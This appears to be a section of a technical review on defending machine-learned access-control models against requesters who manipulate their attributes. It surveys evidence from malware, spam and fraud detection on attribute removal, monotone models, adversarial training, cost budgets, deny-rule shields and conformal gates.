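Heidi can gain access by copying a payroll contractor's record only if the model relies on attributes that she can copy. A defender can train the model to rely on those attributes less, or not at all.

Training helps the model tell Heidi from the real contractor only when they differ in an attribute that she cannot change.

Most of the measurements below come from models that detect malware, spam, fraud or risky loans, and none come from access control. An attacker who gets a malicious file accepted as harmless corresponds to a requester who gets a false permit, and a harmless file flagged as malicious corresponds to a false denial.

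### Leaving changeable attributes out

The simplest method is to remove changeable attributes from the model's inputs. If self-declared expertise is not an input, no claim about expertise can alter the score. If the defender removes every changeable attribute, each requester can present only one input to the model, so there are no alternative inputs to search or verify.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when it cannot use changeable attributes. They set every changeable attribute to zero in both training and testing, and compared the resulting accuracy with that of an ordinary model and a random baseline.

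| Task | Attributes the attacker can change | Accuracy with them | Accuracy without them | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting automated Twitter accounts | Account age, likes, retweets | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Detecting fraudulent payments | Card type, email domain, device type | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting loan repayment | 28 of 33 attributes | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

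Removing the changeable attributes barely reduced accuracy on the Twitter data, so Kireev and colleagues did not test their own defences there. On the loan data, it eliminated about 70% of the model's advantage over the random baseline. They argue that any more elaborate defence has to be more accurate than the model without changeable attributes, since that model is already immune to the attack. A defender can find this minimum accuracy by training the model again without those attributes.

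Removing an attribute discards true information along with false claims. If the organisation removes the expertise attribute, for example, a real expert gets no credit for expertise, even with a certificate. The organisation can reduce this loss by recording declared and certified expertise as separate attributes and removing only the declared one.

In malware detection, attackers can alter nearly every attribute to some extent, but some are much harder to alter than others. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) chose 40 attributes that are difficult to change without the program's source code. They compared these with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand attributes, by running eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each model had detected. A random forest using EMBER withstood all the attacks on 81% of the files, and one using the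 40 chosen attributes did so on 98.5%. The model using the 40 attributes was slightly worse at telling malicious files from harmless ones. Its AUC, the chance that it would rank a random malicious file above a random harmless one, was 94.6%, compared with 96.2% for the model using EMBER.

Gimenez and colleagues also automated the choice of attributes. They took 1,033 altered files, recorded how each attribute had changed, and kept only the attributes that no alteration had lowered. A random forest using these attributes had an AUC of 95.2% and withstood every attack. However, this procedure excludes only attributes that some attack in the sample has lowered, so it can keep an attribute that could be lowered but that nobody has yet tried to lower.

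Removal also fails if another changeable attribute carries the same information. If the defender removes declared expertise but keeps a list of courses that anyone can book, the retrained model may give the courses the weight that expertise used to have.

### Why choosing attributes for accuracy can help the attacker

Developers often reduce the number of attributes because a model with many inputs can learn accidental patterns in its training data. They keep only the attributes that best separate one class from the other, but those attributes may be easy to manipulate.

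In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik studied spammers who evade a filter by replacing a suspicious word with a synonym or a misspelling. If the filter checks for "money" but its developers dropped "cash" to save space, the spammer writes "cash". They trained four types of model on Enron emails, with filters that checked between 5 and 1,000 words, and simulated a spammer who reacted to each filter. The number of words that gave the lowest error tended to be larger with the spammer than without.

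A similar substitution could work against an access system that treats heavy downloading as a sign of risk. Suppose the employees who stole files in the past downloaded them from a web page. A selection program might keep the number of web downloads but drop the number of files copied by a synchronisation program, because that number hardly varied in the old data. An employee who knows this can copy everything through the synchronisation program and look harmless.

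Li and Vorobeychik's simplest remedy is to group interchangeable attributes and give the model one combined value for each group, such as the number of files copied by any route. This method often did better on the Enron emails than two earlier methods designed for spammers who react to the filter, but it did relatively poorly on another email collection.

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues looked for attributes that an attacker cannot change without disabling the malware, which they call conserved features. One detector of malicious PDF files used 6,087 attributes, 8 of them conserved. A standard statistical method for choosing the 8 best attributes for accuracy selected only 3 conserved ones, and the resulting model was easy to evade. Some of the attributes most strongly associated with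 malware reflected attackers' laziness. For example, many malicious files may lack an author's name, but an attacker can easily add one. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) also report that selecting attributes can make a model easier to evade.

A model that used only the 8 conserved attributes was not a good solution either. It withstood every attempt by EvadeML, an attack that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF file. But with the threshold set to give false alarms on 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of malicious ones. For a related detector, Tong and colleagues wrote an attack that disguised the names of the conserved attributes by exploiting a fault in the program that extracted them. This attack evaded a model that used only conserved attributes every time.

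### Monotone models

A monotone model keeps some changeable attributes but fixes the direction in which each can influence the score. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues define it for malware as a model whose malware score never falls when an attribute rises. In access control, a higher score favours the requester, so the condition has the opposite direction. For attributes that a requester can only raise:

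if x ≤ x′, then s(x) ≥ s(x′)

Here x and x′ have the same frozen values, and every other value is at least as high in x′ as in x. If the present record x scores below the threshold t, then s(x′) ≤ s(x) < t, so raising attributes can never turn the refusal into a grant. The highest score in the reachable set is the score of the present record, so the defender can find it without a search. The guarantee still holds after retraining as long as the training program enforces the condition.

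If a protected log counts failed logins, a requester can raise the count by typing a wrong password but cannot lower it. An ordinary model might learn that busy administrators often have three failures, and so give a higher score for three than for none. A requester could exploit this by deliberately failing to log in three times. A monotone model prevents this because extra failures can never raise its score.

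Incer and colleagues sorted attributes by the direction in which an attacker could easily change them. Applied to access control, their approach gives these constraints:

| What the requester can do | Constraint on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Job role set by the personnel office |
| Only raise or add the attribute | Raising it must never raise the score | Failed logins in a protected log |
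| Only lower or remove the attribute | Lowering it must never raise the score | Signed clearance that the requester can withhold |
| Both | Leave the attribute out | Self-declared expertise |

If the system treats a missing clearance as the lowest one, the constraint on clearances also prevents requesters from gaining access by hiding theirs.

Incer and colleagues tested a monotone tree ensemble on records of 1.1 million programs from 2011 to 2014. They kept 8 of 13 attribute categories and dropped those that attackers could change freely, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. On average over five dates, the ordinary model detected 74.6% of malware and the monotone one 61.9%, both with false alarms on about 1% of harmless programs. The comparison does not separate the loss due to the dropped attributes from the loss due to the monotonicity constraint.

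Running an ordinary and a monotone model together recovered most of the loss. The pair flagged a program if either model did, and detected 73% of malware with a false alarm rate of about 1%. The monotone model accounted for 56 percentage points, which an attacker limited to the assumed changes could not reduce. The other 17 points came from the ordinary model alone, and an attacker could still evade those detections. An access system could likewise refuse a request if either model refuses it.

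The constraint has to apply to the whole model. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested this on a neural network that detects Android malware. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of malware that a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. When only the last layer's weights were non-negative, F1 fell from 37.5 to 17.5, and a white-box attacker who added harmless code could still evade the network every time. The earlier layers still had negative weights, so an added attribute could lower an intermediate value and, through it, the malware score. Making all the weights non-negative stopped the attacks but reduced F1 to 13.1.

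The paper's own design, MalSets, loses less F1 than the other monotone models it was compared with. It converts each attribute separately into a list of numbers, takes the largest number at each position across all the attributes, and sums these maxima using non-negative weights. Adding an attribute can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the malware score cannot fall. None of the five attacks tested evaded MalSets, though each could add as many as 100 pieces of harmless code. Its F1 was 38.4, compared with 48.1 for the same design without the constraint on the final weights, a relative loss of 20%. The other monotone models lost between 23% and 65%.

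Microsoft points out that an attacker can still evade a monotone model by removing malicious attributes. Gimenez and colleagues found that a monotone model can do worse than an ordinary one if attackers can both raise and lower its attributes. On the EMBER attributes, their monotone network withstood the attacks on 71.5% of files, compared with 82% for an ordinary network. Some EMBER attributes are proportions, which an attacker can lower by adding more of something else. An access system that used the proportion of failed logins would have the same problem, because a requester could lower that proportion, though not the number of failures, by logging in successfully many times.

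A combination of attributes can be safe from manipulation even when the individual attributes are not. For example, a program's author can replace one file-opening command with an equivalent one, which changes the count of each command but not their sum. ERDALT, a method by Gimenez and colleagues, learns such combinations from examples of attacks and feeds them into a monotone network. It withstood the attacks on 96% of files, with an AUC of 93%. The protection depends on the examples including the changes attackers will make.

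The main limitation of monotone models in access control is that many changeable attributes count in the requester's favour. Under the monotonicity constraint, claiming more expertise must never raise the score. If real experts should have more access, the best a simple additive model can then do is give expertise a weight of zero, which is the same as removing it. Monotone models are more useful for facts that count against a requester and cannot be erased by them.

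### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the model also learns from attacked records. If θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training record and y for the correct decision, training looks for

min over θ of the average of max loss(f_θ(z), y), where z ranges over R(x)

The inner maximum is the altered record on which the model does worst, and the outer minimum is the set of weights that does best on those records. In practice, a program attacks the current model, uses the altered records to adjust the weights, and then attacks the updated model. To prevent false permits, the program needs to alter only requests that the model should refuse. It can leave the others unchanged, since honest users have no reason to make themselves look worse.

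The earlier worked example used the score −2 + 3·role + 1.5·expertise + 1·login activity and granted access above 0. The first requester scored −1.6, which the usual logistic formula converts to a grant probability of 0.17 and a loss of 0.18. Because this loss is small, ordinary training changes the weights little. But the requester can raise the score to +0.5 by changing expertise and login activity while the role stays fixed, and the loss is then 0.97. Adversarial training uses this larger loss, so it reduces the weights of expertise and login activity.

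Suppose the weights on expertise and login activity fall to 0.8 and 0.6. The requester's highest possible score is now −2 + 0.8 + 0.6 = −0.6, so the system refuses access. It also refuses the honest expert with a role of 0.3, expertise of 0.9 and login activity of 0.2, who scores −2 + 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.12 = −0.26. Proof of expertise would have restored the expert's access under a value cap, but it makes no difference here because the model gives less weight to all expertise, proven or not. Separate attributes for declared and certified expertise would solve this problem as well.

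Adversarial training does not guarantee anything by itself, so a defender who wants a guarantee still has to verify the finished model.

The choice of R(x) is also critical. Tong and colleagues trained two PDF malware detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, on different sets of altered files. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files and counted how many it failed to get past each detector.

| Alterations used in training | SL2013 | Hidost |
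|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| Changes to any attribute, with a penalty on size | 62% | 70% |
| The same, but with conserved attributes frozen | 87% | 100% |
| Alterations produced by EvadeML itself | 96% | 98% |

If the simulated attacker can change any attribute, the model trains on files that could not exist. It may then learn to discount conserved attributes, which are its most reliable evidence. Similarly, in access control, a training attack that could change the job role would lower the weight the model gives the role, even if no requester can alter it. The penalty on the size of changes causes the opposite problem by discouraging large changes that a real attacker could easily make.

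Training on EvadeML's output gave the best result for SL2013, but most of the models trained this way failed every time against MalGAN, another attack, which evades detection only by adding attributes. The models trained with conserved attributes frozen withstood MalGAN every time. A defender should therefore train against everything the requester can change, not just the output of one attack program.

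If the changeable attributes in an access record are categories with few values, the training program can list every reachable record and find the worst one exactly. When Heidi could alter her department, clearance and job title, the consistency constraints left only 12 records to try.

In recent tests by Gimenez and colleagues, about 95% of attacks failed against adversarially trained tree models, with no loss of AUC. Removing the vulnerable attributes stopped every attack but lowered the AUC.

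Herzog and colleagues tested a harder case, in which an attacker adapts over 30 months. Every month, each model learned from 400 newly labelled apps, the ones it was least certain about, while a white-box attacker altered all the malware. With this retraining, the attacker's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 20% and 26% against the two models that improved most. Some models barely improved, and the attacker still evaded one linear model every time. MalSets, which has a guarantee, had the highest F1 under attack, at 38.4. The best model without a guarantee scored 36.7 under attack, down from 48.1 when there were no attacks.

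*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) compares seven defences adapted from image recognition, using more than 200 models in five scenarios from finance, healthcare and security. It tests them with the Constrained Adaptive Attack, which combines gradient and genetic search and respects rules between attributes. It also compares training with and without hundreds of thousands of realistic synthetic records. Access control has no comparable benchmark where a defender could look up how well a defence works.

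Adversarial training can also cause more false denials. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that earlier retraining on altered files had drastically increased false alarms. This happens when altered malicious files resemble harmless ones, so a model trained to reject the altered files also rejects the harmless ones.

### Prices and budgets

Cost-aware training assigns each change a price and limits what the attacker can spend. Kireev and colleagues add up the prices of the individual changes:

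c(x, z) = c₁(x₁, z₁) + … + cₙ(xₙ, zₙ) ≤ ε

Here ε is the limit on the attacker's total effort, and training uses only altered records z within that limit. The effort can differ by direction, so adding a year to an account's age may take a different amount of effort than subtracting one. The defender does not need to know the exact effort each change takes. If the estimates are too low, the model resists stronger attackers than necessary, though it may lose accuracy.

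Finding the attacker's best affordable alteration can take thousands of evaluations of the model, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. Kireev and colleagues therefore allow partial changes of category during training, each costing the same fraction of the cheapest full change. If the cheapest change of card type costs 2, moving halfway to another type costs 1. The resulting set of altered records includes every real record the attacker can afford, plus some impossible ones. A model that withstands the whole set also withstands the real attacks, but training against the impossible records may reduce its accuracy.

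They tested this on the payment and loan data. Nearly every attack on an undefended neural network for payments succeeded, with an average profit of $125. After training, attackers had substantial success only if they spent more than the budget the defender had assumed. Training for a budget of 10 gave little protection against an attacker with a budget of 1,000. Training for too large a budget reduced accuracy. On the payment data, a budget of 30 reduced it so much that removing the changeable attributes would have been better.

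For tree ensembles, *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019), by Chen and colleagues, instead limits the change to each attribute value separately. Suppose a tree tests whether expertise is above 0.6, and a requester can raise it by up to 0.3. Requesters with expertise between 0.3 and 0.6 could then cross the threshold, so the training program has to consider both outcomes of the test for them. Separate limits make this calculation easier, but Kireev and colleagues object that such limits don't account for the total cost of an attack, a weakness that value caps share.

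If the model treats an attribute as expensive to change rather than impossible to change, a requester may still pay to change it when the resource is worth more than the assumed budget. Take the adversarially trained model from the worked example, with the score −2 + 3·role + 0.8·expertise + 0.6·login activity. Suppose a false claim of full expertise costs the requester 20, two months of daily logins cost 60, and bribing a clerk to enter the highest role costs 500. The defender trains the model for a budget of 100. Within that budget, the requester can afford both the claim and the logins, but they raise the score only to −0.6, and the engine refuses access. If the file is worth 5,000, however, the requester may pay the bribe. With the original expertise of 0.2 and login activity of 0.1, the score is then −2 + 3 + 0.16 + 0.06 = +1.22, and the engine grants access.

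Kireev and colleagues address this by letting the budget depend on what the attacker stands to gain. If g(x) is the gain from a successful attack and τ is the smallest profit that would make it worthwhile, the budget becomes

ε(x) = g(x) − τ

or zero if this is negative. On the loan data, training against attackers who wanted a profit of at least 1 million reduced their success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy. Training with the same budget for every applicant helped little against attackers who sought profit, and one such budget even increased their profit. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend budgets based on gain when the defender does not know what the attacker wants.

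Suppose the requester would attack the file worth 5,000 only for a profit of at least 1,000. The requester would then spend up to 4,000, which is more than enough to pay for the bribe, the false claim and the logins together. Because the requester can reach any combination of the three attributes, a model that reliably refuses this requester has to refuse everyone, including people who really have the highest role. Training cannot solve this, so the organisation has to raise the price of obtaining the role above 4,000, for instance by requiring approval from a second department, or find another attribute that the requester cannot change.

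### What would have to hold in access control

Removing changeable attributes may reduce accuracy less in access control than in malware detection, because the organisation sets many of the attributes, whereas a malware author writes the whole file. This is true only if the attributes the organisation sets predict the right decision. Two employees with the same role, department and clearance may need different access because only one is working on a certain project. If employees can add themselves to projects, removing the project list as a changeable attribute would remove the only evidence of that difference.

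A monotone model also needs records that contain enough evidence against a request. Malware often has to do something suspicious, such as encrypting files, and a detector can keep that evidence however much harmless code surrounds it. An improper access request may contain nothing suspicious. Heidi's request for the payroll file, for example, is improper because she has no reason to open it. Categories such as department are also difficult, because sales is neither higher nor lower than payroll. The organisation would have to freeze the department, remove it, or replace it with an ordered attribute, such as the number of approvals a transfer requires.

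Setting a budget requires believable prices. Kireev and colleagues could base theirs on things that attackers buy, such as automated accounts. No similar price list exists for persuading a colleague to change a record, and an employee may care more about the risk of dismissal than about money. The defender also has to estimate what each file is worth to the person who wants it.

Finally, the past decisions have to be correct. If someone got into the payroll system last year by lying about their expertise and nobody noticed, the training data lists that request as properly granted. Adversarial training alters only requests labeled as refusals, so it would not change this one, and the model would learn to grant similar requests.

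## Fixed deny rules placed around the model

A shield is a small fixed program with a list of requests that the system must always refuse, such as a request to approve one's own expense claim. It refuses these requests regardless of the model's output, which limits the damage from the model's mistakes without changing the model.

Engineers can verify a shield's code and measure a model's errors. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati point out that neither step shows whether the deny list is correct, so they checked some lists themselves.

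### What the shield guarantees

The model goes first. It reads a request x and proposes a decision a, which then passes through the shield:

shield(x, a) = refuse, if x matches a deny rule

shield(x, a) = a, otherwise

Suppose Ivan asks to approve his own expense claim and the model would grant the request. The shield refuses it because a deny rule forbids people from approving their own claims. Judy asks to open a payroll file she has no reason to see, and the model wrongly grants that too. The shield allows it because no deny rule covers payroll files.

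Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati prove that both outcomes hold in general. If the shield works correctly, runs on every request and receives intact attributes, the system never grants a listed request and follows the model's proposal on every other request. Listed requests stay blocked even if an attacker controls the model completely, for instance through poisoned training logs, but such an attacker can still get any unlisted request granted.

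With corrupted inputs, the shield may fail to recognise a listed request. Ivan could file the claim under a colleague's name, so that the record shows two different people. The guarantee then becomes a bound:

share of listed requests granted ≤ share of listed requests that the shield fails to recognise

If altered records hide 150 of 1,000 listed requests, the system grants at most those 150. It grants all 150 if the model permits every request, and 50 if the model would permit a third of them.

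The shield can also wrongly match an unlisted request to a listed one, but this only causes a false denial. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately, because a combined error rate could make a system look unsafe when it only refuses too much.

Languages for written policies use the same idea. In Cedar, a rule that forbids a request overrides every rule that permits it, and the documentation describes forbid rules as "guardrails". An administrator can understand a forbid rule without reading the permit rules, including any added later. Cedar refuses requests that no rule covers, whereas a shielded system leaves them to the model.

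These proofs depend on the rest of the system. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati assume, without testing it, that nobody can bypass the shield, replay an old message or change a record between the check and the file opening. They also assume that the list contains only requests the organisation wants to refuse.

### Why deny rules copied from policy text go wrong

The obvious source for a deny list is the organisation's policy document. To test how well this works, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati used all five policies in a public collection that *ABAC Lab* (Bui, Mauvais and colleagues, 2025) describes. Each policy has an English description and a set of formal rules. Three are small, handmade examples about a university, a hospital and project management. The other two, E-Document and Workforce, come from case studies of software that real companies offer, although a program generated their users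 and resources.

E-Document has 500 users, 300 resources and four operations, which makes 600,000 possible requests. Its 25 rules grant 32,961 of them, or 5.5%. Workforce has 794,250 possible requests and 28 rules. Both are small enough for a program to check every request.

For the audit, someone read only the English description and turned each sentence that sounded like a prohibition into a deny rule. The rules were fixed before testing, so nobody could adjust them after seeing the results. A program then tested each rule against every possible request and counted the requests that the rule would refuse but the policy grants. A deny rule with even one such conflict is unsound.

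Some deny rules fail because the writer misread the text. For example, the hospital policy states that an item's author can read it, so a deny rule against everyone else adds a restriction that the sentence does not contain. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati counted these cases separately and focused on sentences that do state a restriction, typically with the word "only". They found such sentences only in E-Document and Workforce.

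One of the two researchers wrote the first set of deny rules. Because that person had seen the audit results, they also had three language models write rules without giving them the results. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if an organisation used each full list without checking it.

| Writer | Deny rules from stated restrictions | Unsound | E-Document grants refused | Workforce grants refused |
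|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 23 | 16 (70%) | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 | 18 (50%) | 16% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | 22 (58%) | 27% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 70% | 78% |

The writers often failed on the same sentences, and fifteen sentences led every writer who used them to produce an unsound deny rule. The three models come from one company and may share weaknesses, and nobody has yet run the test with professional policy writers. However, the conflicts are facts about the two policies, regardless of who wrote the deny rules.

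#### The invoice example

E-Document is a service that several companies share. In the part of its policy about a company called Large Bank, rule 7 lets only members of the sales department send, view or search invoices. The researcher turned this into a deny rule that refuses these operations on any invoice unless the user works in sales. The deny rule covers 61,932 possible requests, and the policy grants 6,489 of those.

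Some of the conflicts involve auditors. Rule 12, in another subsection about the same bank, lets them read invoices. The formal policy grants a request if any rule allows it, so an auditor may view an invoice even though rule 7 doesn't permit it. The "only" in rule 7 applies just within its own subsection, but a deny rule applies everywhere and overrides every grant.

Such rules can do more harm together than separately. The researcher wrote another deny rule, based on a sentence about a different company, that stops anyone outside a secretary's office from viewing an invoice. Nobody's department is both sales and secretary, so the two rules together would refuse every request to view an invoice.

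This caused nearly all the conflicts. Across the four writers, rules other than the one the deny rule was based on granted 97% of the wrongly refused requests. For 86% of these requests, all the rules that granted them were in other subsections.

Adding the company's name to a deny rule sometimes makes the rule sound. In Workforce, one company lets only its provisioning group receive stock refill notifications, while another lets only its technician support do so. The researcher's deny rule for the first company omitted the company's name and conflicted with 20 grants to people at the second. All three language models wrote sound versions that included the name. But adding the name would fix only 11 of the 79 unsound deny rules, because many conflicts occur within a single company, as with the bank's auditors.

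Narrowing a deny rule can also keep it from conflicting with the policy. One of the researcher's deny rules stopped all unregistered users from sending documents. It covered 35,100 requests, including 543 that the policy grants. When the researcher limited it to unregistered customers, it covered 12,000 requests, none of which the policy grants.

#### Checking the list

Testing all the researcher's deny rules took about a tenth of a second on a 2014 laptop. Testing a random sample of requests is a poor substitute, because if a deny rule has 400 conflicts among 600,000 possible requests, a sample of 1,000 misses them all about half the time.

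A deny rule can also fail by covering no requests. E-Document restricts what registered private receivers may do, but all 16 private receivers in the data are unregistered. All three language models wrote a deny rule from this restriction, and none of these rules matched any request. The rules were still sound, but only because they refused nothing and so could not refuse a legitimate request. Of the 113 deny rules that the models wrote, 12 were empty in this way. A defender should therefore also count how many requests each rule covers. An empty rule protects nothing now, but it may still be worth keeping in case, for example, a private receiver registers later.

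Automatic translation into code can produce empty rules for another reason. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) asked a language model to turn English policy statements into executable rules. With a single direct prompt, the language model wrote working deny rules for 3 of 8 prohibitions. A longer procedure, which first extracted the user, action and resource and then tested the code, produced working rules for 7 of 8. Eight prohibitions are too few for a reliable rate. The faulty versions often just made refusal the default. A default applies only when nothing grants the request, so it can't stop a grant from another rule or from an access control model. This fault is easy to overlook because the code runs without errors and passes the usual validity checks.

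The exhaustive check is difficult mainly because it needs a complete formal policy for comparison. An organisation that had one could apply it directly and would have less reason to use a model. Without one, an organisation can run each deny rule over its past decisions and ask the people responsible about every grant the rule would have refused. This would reveal the auditors' access to invoices if an auditor had opened one during the period those decisions cover. It would miss rare but legitimate requests, and some of the grants it flags may be old false permits that the rule is right to refuse.

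The check also has to be repeated when the policy, the users or the resources change. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati removed one condition at a time from the sound deny rules that the researcher had based on stated restrictions. This produced 21 broader rules, 14 of which were unsound. A rule this close to a conflict could become unsound when a department gets new duties, even if nobody edits the rule.

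### What the shield changes in a complete system

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati then put shields around tree ensembles trained for E-Document and Workforce. They had randomly reversed 15% of the training decisions to imitate mistakes in the records. They had also given the rare grants extra weight in training, which makes false permits more likely.

They compared two deny lists by the same researcher. The checked list contained only the deny rules that had passed the test. It covered 4.2% of E-Document's possible requests and 15.7% of Workforce's. The unchecked list contained every deny rule the researcher had written for each policy. The last column of the table refers to requests covered by the checked list.

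| Policy | System | False permits | False denials | Listed requests granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Document | Model alone | 30.3% | 5.8% | 41.5% |
| E-Document | With checked list | 28.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| E-Document | With unchecked list | 8.0% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Workforce | Model alone | 19.8% | 3.1% | 21.1% |
| Workforce | With checked list | 16.4% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Workforce | With unchecked list | 15.8% | 58.0% | 0% |

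On E-Document, the model alone would have granted 41% of the requests on the checked list. The shield blocked all of them, as the proof requires, without causing any new false denials.

However, the system still granted 28.4% of the requests that E-Document refuses, because most of them were not on the list. A shield therefore suits a small number of requests that would do serious harm, and it can't make up for a poor model. More deny rules would extend the protection, but each new rule could block a legitimate request.

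On E-Document, the unchecked list lowered false permits further than the checked list did, to 8.0%, but it also denied more than half of the legitimate requests. On Workforce, it reduced false permits by only 0.6 percentage points more than the checked list, while false denials rose from 3.1% to 58.0%. An unsound deny rule is also hard to notice in daily use, because an auditor who can't open an invoice sees an ordinary refusal, and an administrator may blame the model for being too cautious.

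### When the shield reads altered or missing attributes

A shield reads attributes too, so a requester may be able to deceive it. To measure this, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati wrote a synthetic policy for a critical resource, with 15 rules and a provision for emergency access. They corrupted the shield's input in several ways and counted how many listed requests it failed to recognise. They ran each test with two models, one trained normally and one that permits every request, as an attacker who controlled the model would want.

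| Fault | Listed requests unrecognised | Listed requests granted by the ordinary model | Listed requests granted by the model that always permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing attributes | 59.8% | 2.8% | 59.8% |
| Out-of-date policy | 14.8% | 2.9% | 14.8% |
| Attributes that wrongly match the deny list | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Missing attributes weakened the shield the most. It failed to recognise about 60% of the listed requests, and the always-permit model then granted all the requests it missed. In the last test, the shield wrongly refused 44% of the unlisted requests but let no listed request through, as expected from the proof.

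The ordinary model refused most of the requests that the shield missed, which provides some protection. But an attacker could exceed the 2.8%, because the test did not include attackers who also altered the remaining attributes to deceive the model.

The damage comes entirely from records that no longer contain the information the shield needs to recognise a listed request. Even a model that permits every request can't grant a listed one that the shield recognises. Retraining the model or verifying the shield's code would not restore a missing attribute.

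Systems without a learned model have the same weakness. In Cedar, a rule that refers to a missing attribute can produce an error, which causes Cedar to skip the rule. Attribute hiding is therefore possible, because withholding an attribute can make Cedar skip a forbid rule that depends on it.

The blog One Cloud Please gives an example of a Cedar forbid rule that fails without an attacker. The rule blocks connections to an administrator's endpoint unless the request is marked as coming from the administrators' network. For requests from elsewhere, the application leaves the mark out instead of recording "false". The rule then produces an error, so Cedar skips it, and a general permit rule grants the connection.

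Cedar's designers considered refusing every request that causes an error, but decided against it because adding one faulty rule to an application with 100 working ones could make it suddenly refuse everyone. Cedar reports errors along with its decision, so an application can still choose to refuse a request when a forbid rule has failed. Refusing is probably the better choice for a short list of dangerous requests, since fewer people depend on those requests every day.

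A shield can treat a missing attribute as matching a deny rule, but this can cause false denials when records are incomplete. This approach does not protect against false values, so the deny list should depend on attested attributes wherever possible.

Research on agents with unreliable sensors deals with a similar problem. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a shield that works without information about the agent's true situation. In a case study, agents using it were less likely to reach unsafe situations than agents using shields that assume perfect perception, but its safety guarantee is only probabilistic. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) converts a shield designed for a known situation into one that works from past observations and actions. An access system faces a harder problem if an attacker causes the uncertainty,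 because the attacker can choose which facts to hide.

### A statistical gate, and why manipulation defeats it

The shield doesn't change the model's decisions on requests outside the deny list, so Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also tested a gate that limits false permits across all requests. The gate uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases so that a chosen error rate holds on average, whatever type of model produced the scores.

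The gate needs a set of n calibration requests that the system should refuse and that the model has not seen in training. It works as follows:

1. Compute the model's score for each calibration request, meaning the probability it gives to a grant.
2. Compute the score s(x) of the new request x.
3. Count how many calibration requests scored at least as high, and compute p(x) = (1 + that number) / (n + 1).
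4. Grant the request only if p(x) is at most α, the chosen limit on false permits.

Suppose there are 199 calibration requests and α is 5%. If 5 of them scored at least as high as the new request, p is 6/200, or 3%, and the gate grants the new request. If 12 did, p is 13/200, or 6.5%, and the gate refuses it. The gate therefore grants a request only if very few improper requests score as high.

On average, the gate grants at most a share α of the requests it should refuse. This guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means roughly that new improper requests come from the same population as the calibration requests, so any of them is equally likely to have the highest score.

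Because the limit is an average, it doesn't protect any particular group of requests. If listed requests make up a tenth of those that the system should refuse, a gate with a 5% limit could grant half of the listed requests and still meet its target, provided it refused all the others. On the synthetic policy, the gate granted 4.6% of the listed requests with a 5% limit, and it still granted some with a 0.5% limit.

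The gate can stop improper requests that the shield's deny list omits. Without the gate, the model granted 27.6% of these requests, with or without the shield. A gate with a limit of 1% reduced this to 11.3%. However, the gate also caused many false denials on E-Document and Workforce. A system can use both the gate and the shield, as long as the shield runs last.

#### What happens to the guarantee under attack

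Heidi asks for a payroll file she should not see. Her true record scores 0.30, and 80 of the 199 calibration requests scored at least as high. Her p is therefore 81/200, or 40.5%, and the gate denies access. She then edits her department and expertise until the model scores her request at 0.85. Only three calibration requests scored at least that high, so p falls to 4/200, or 2%, and the gate grants access.

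The calculation is correct, but the calibration requests came from people who had not edited their records. Few of those requests reached 0.85 by chance, whereas Heidi kept editing her record until hers did. If everyone who should be refused did the same, the gate could grant all their requests. The bound on the shield's errors still holds, because it does not require new requests to resemble old ones.

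The size of this effect has been measured on network traffic, though not on access control. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) tested models that sort traffic into five classes, such as normal use or a kind of attack. It used conformal prediction to return a set of possible classes, with the aim that the set would contain the right one 95% of the time. The study then randomly changed the attributes that an attacker controls, without optimising the changes to deceive the model. After these changes, the set contained the right class only 39% of the time on one data set and 85% on another.

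Calibrating on altered records brings the rate back up if the defender knows how the attacker will alter them. In Li's tests the rate returned to about 95%, but on the data set with the worst failure, the prediction sets then contained 4.2 of the five classes on average, which makes them almost useless. An equivalent access gate would refuse nearly everyone whose score an attacker could imitate.

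The defender also has to guess the attack correctly. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) calibrated image classifiers on attacked images, and the error rate stayed close to its target only for a limited range of attack strengths. In Li's tests, the defender calibrated on randomly altered traffic, but an attacker who could repeatedly query the model's score still pushed the rate as much as 19 percentage points below the target.

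The guarantee holds exactly if the model reads only attributes that the attacker cannot influence. Li proves this for any attacker who can change only the other attributes, even one who knows the threshold and the correct answer. Editing the record then leaves the score unchanged, so Heidi's p would stay at 40.5%. In 180 attempted attacks on three language models, the input that the model read never changed. Restricting the input this way reduced accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points, the same kind of loss as leaving changeable attributes out of an access model.

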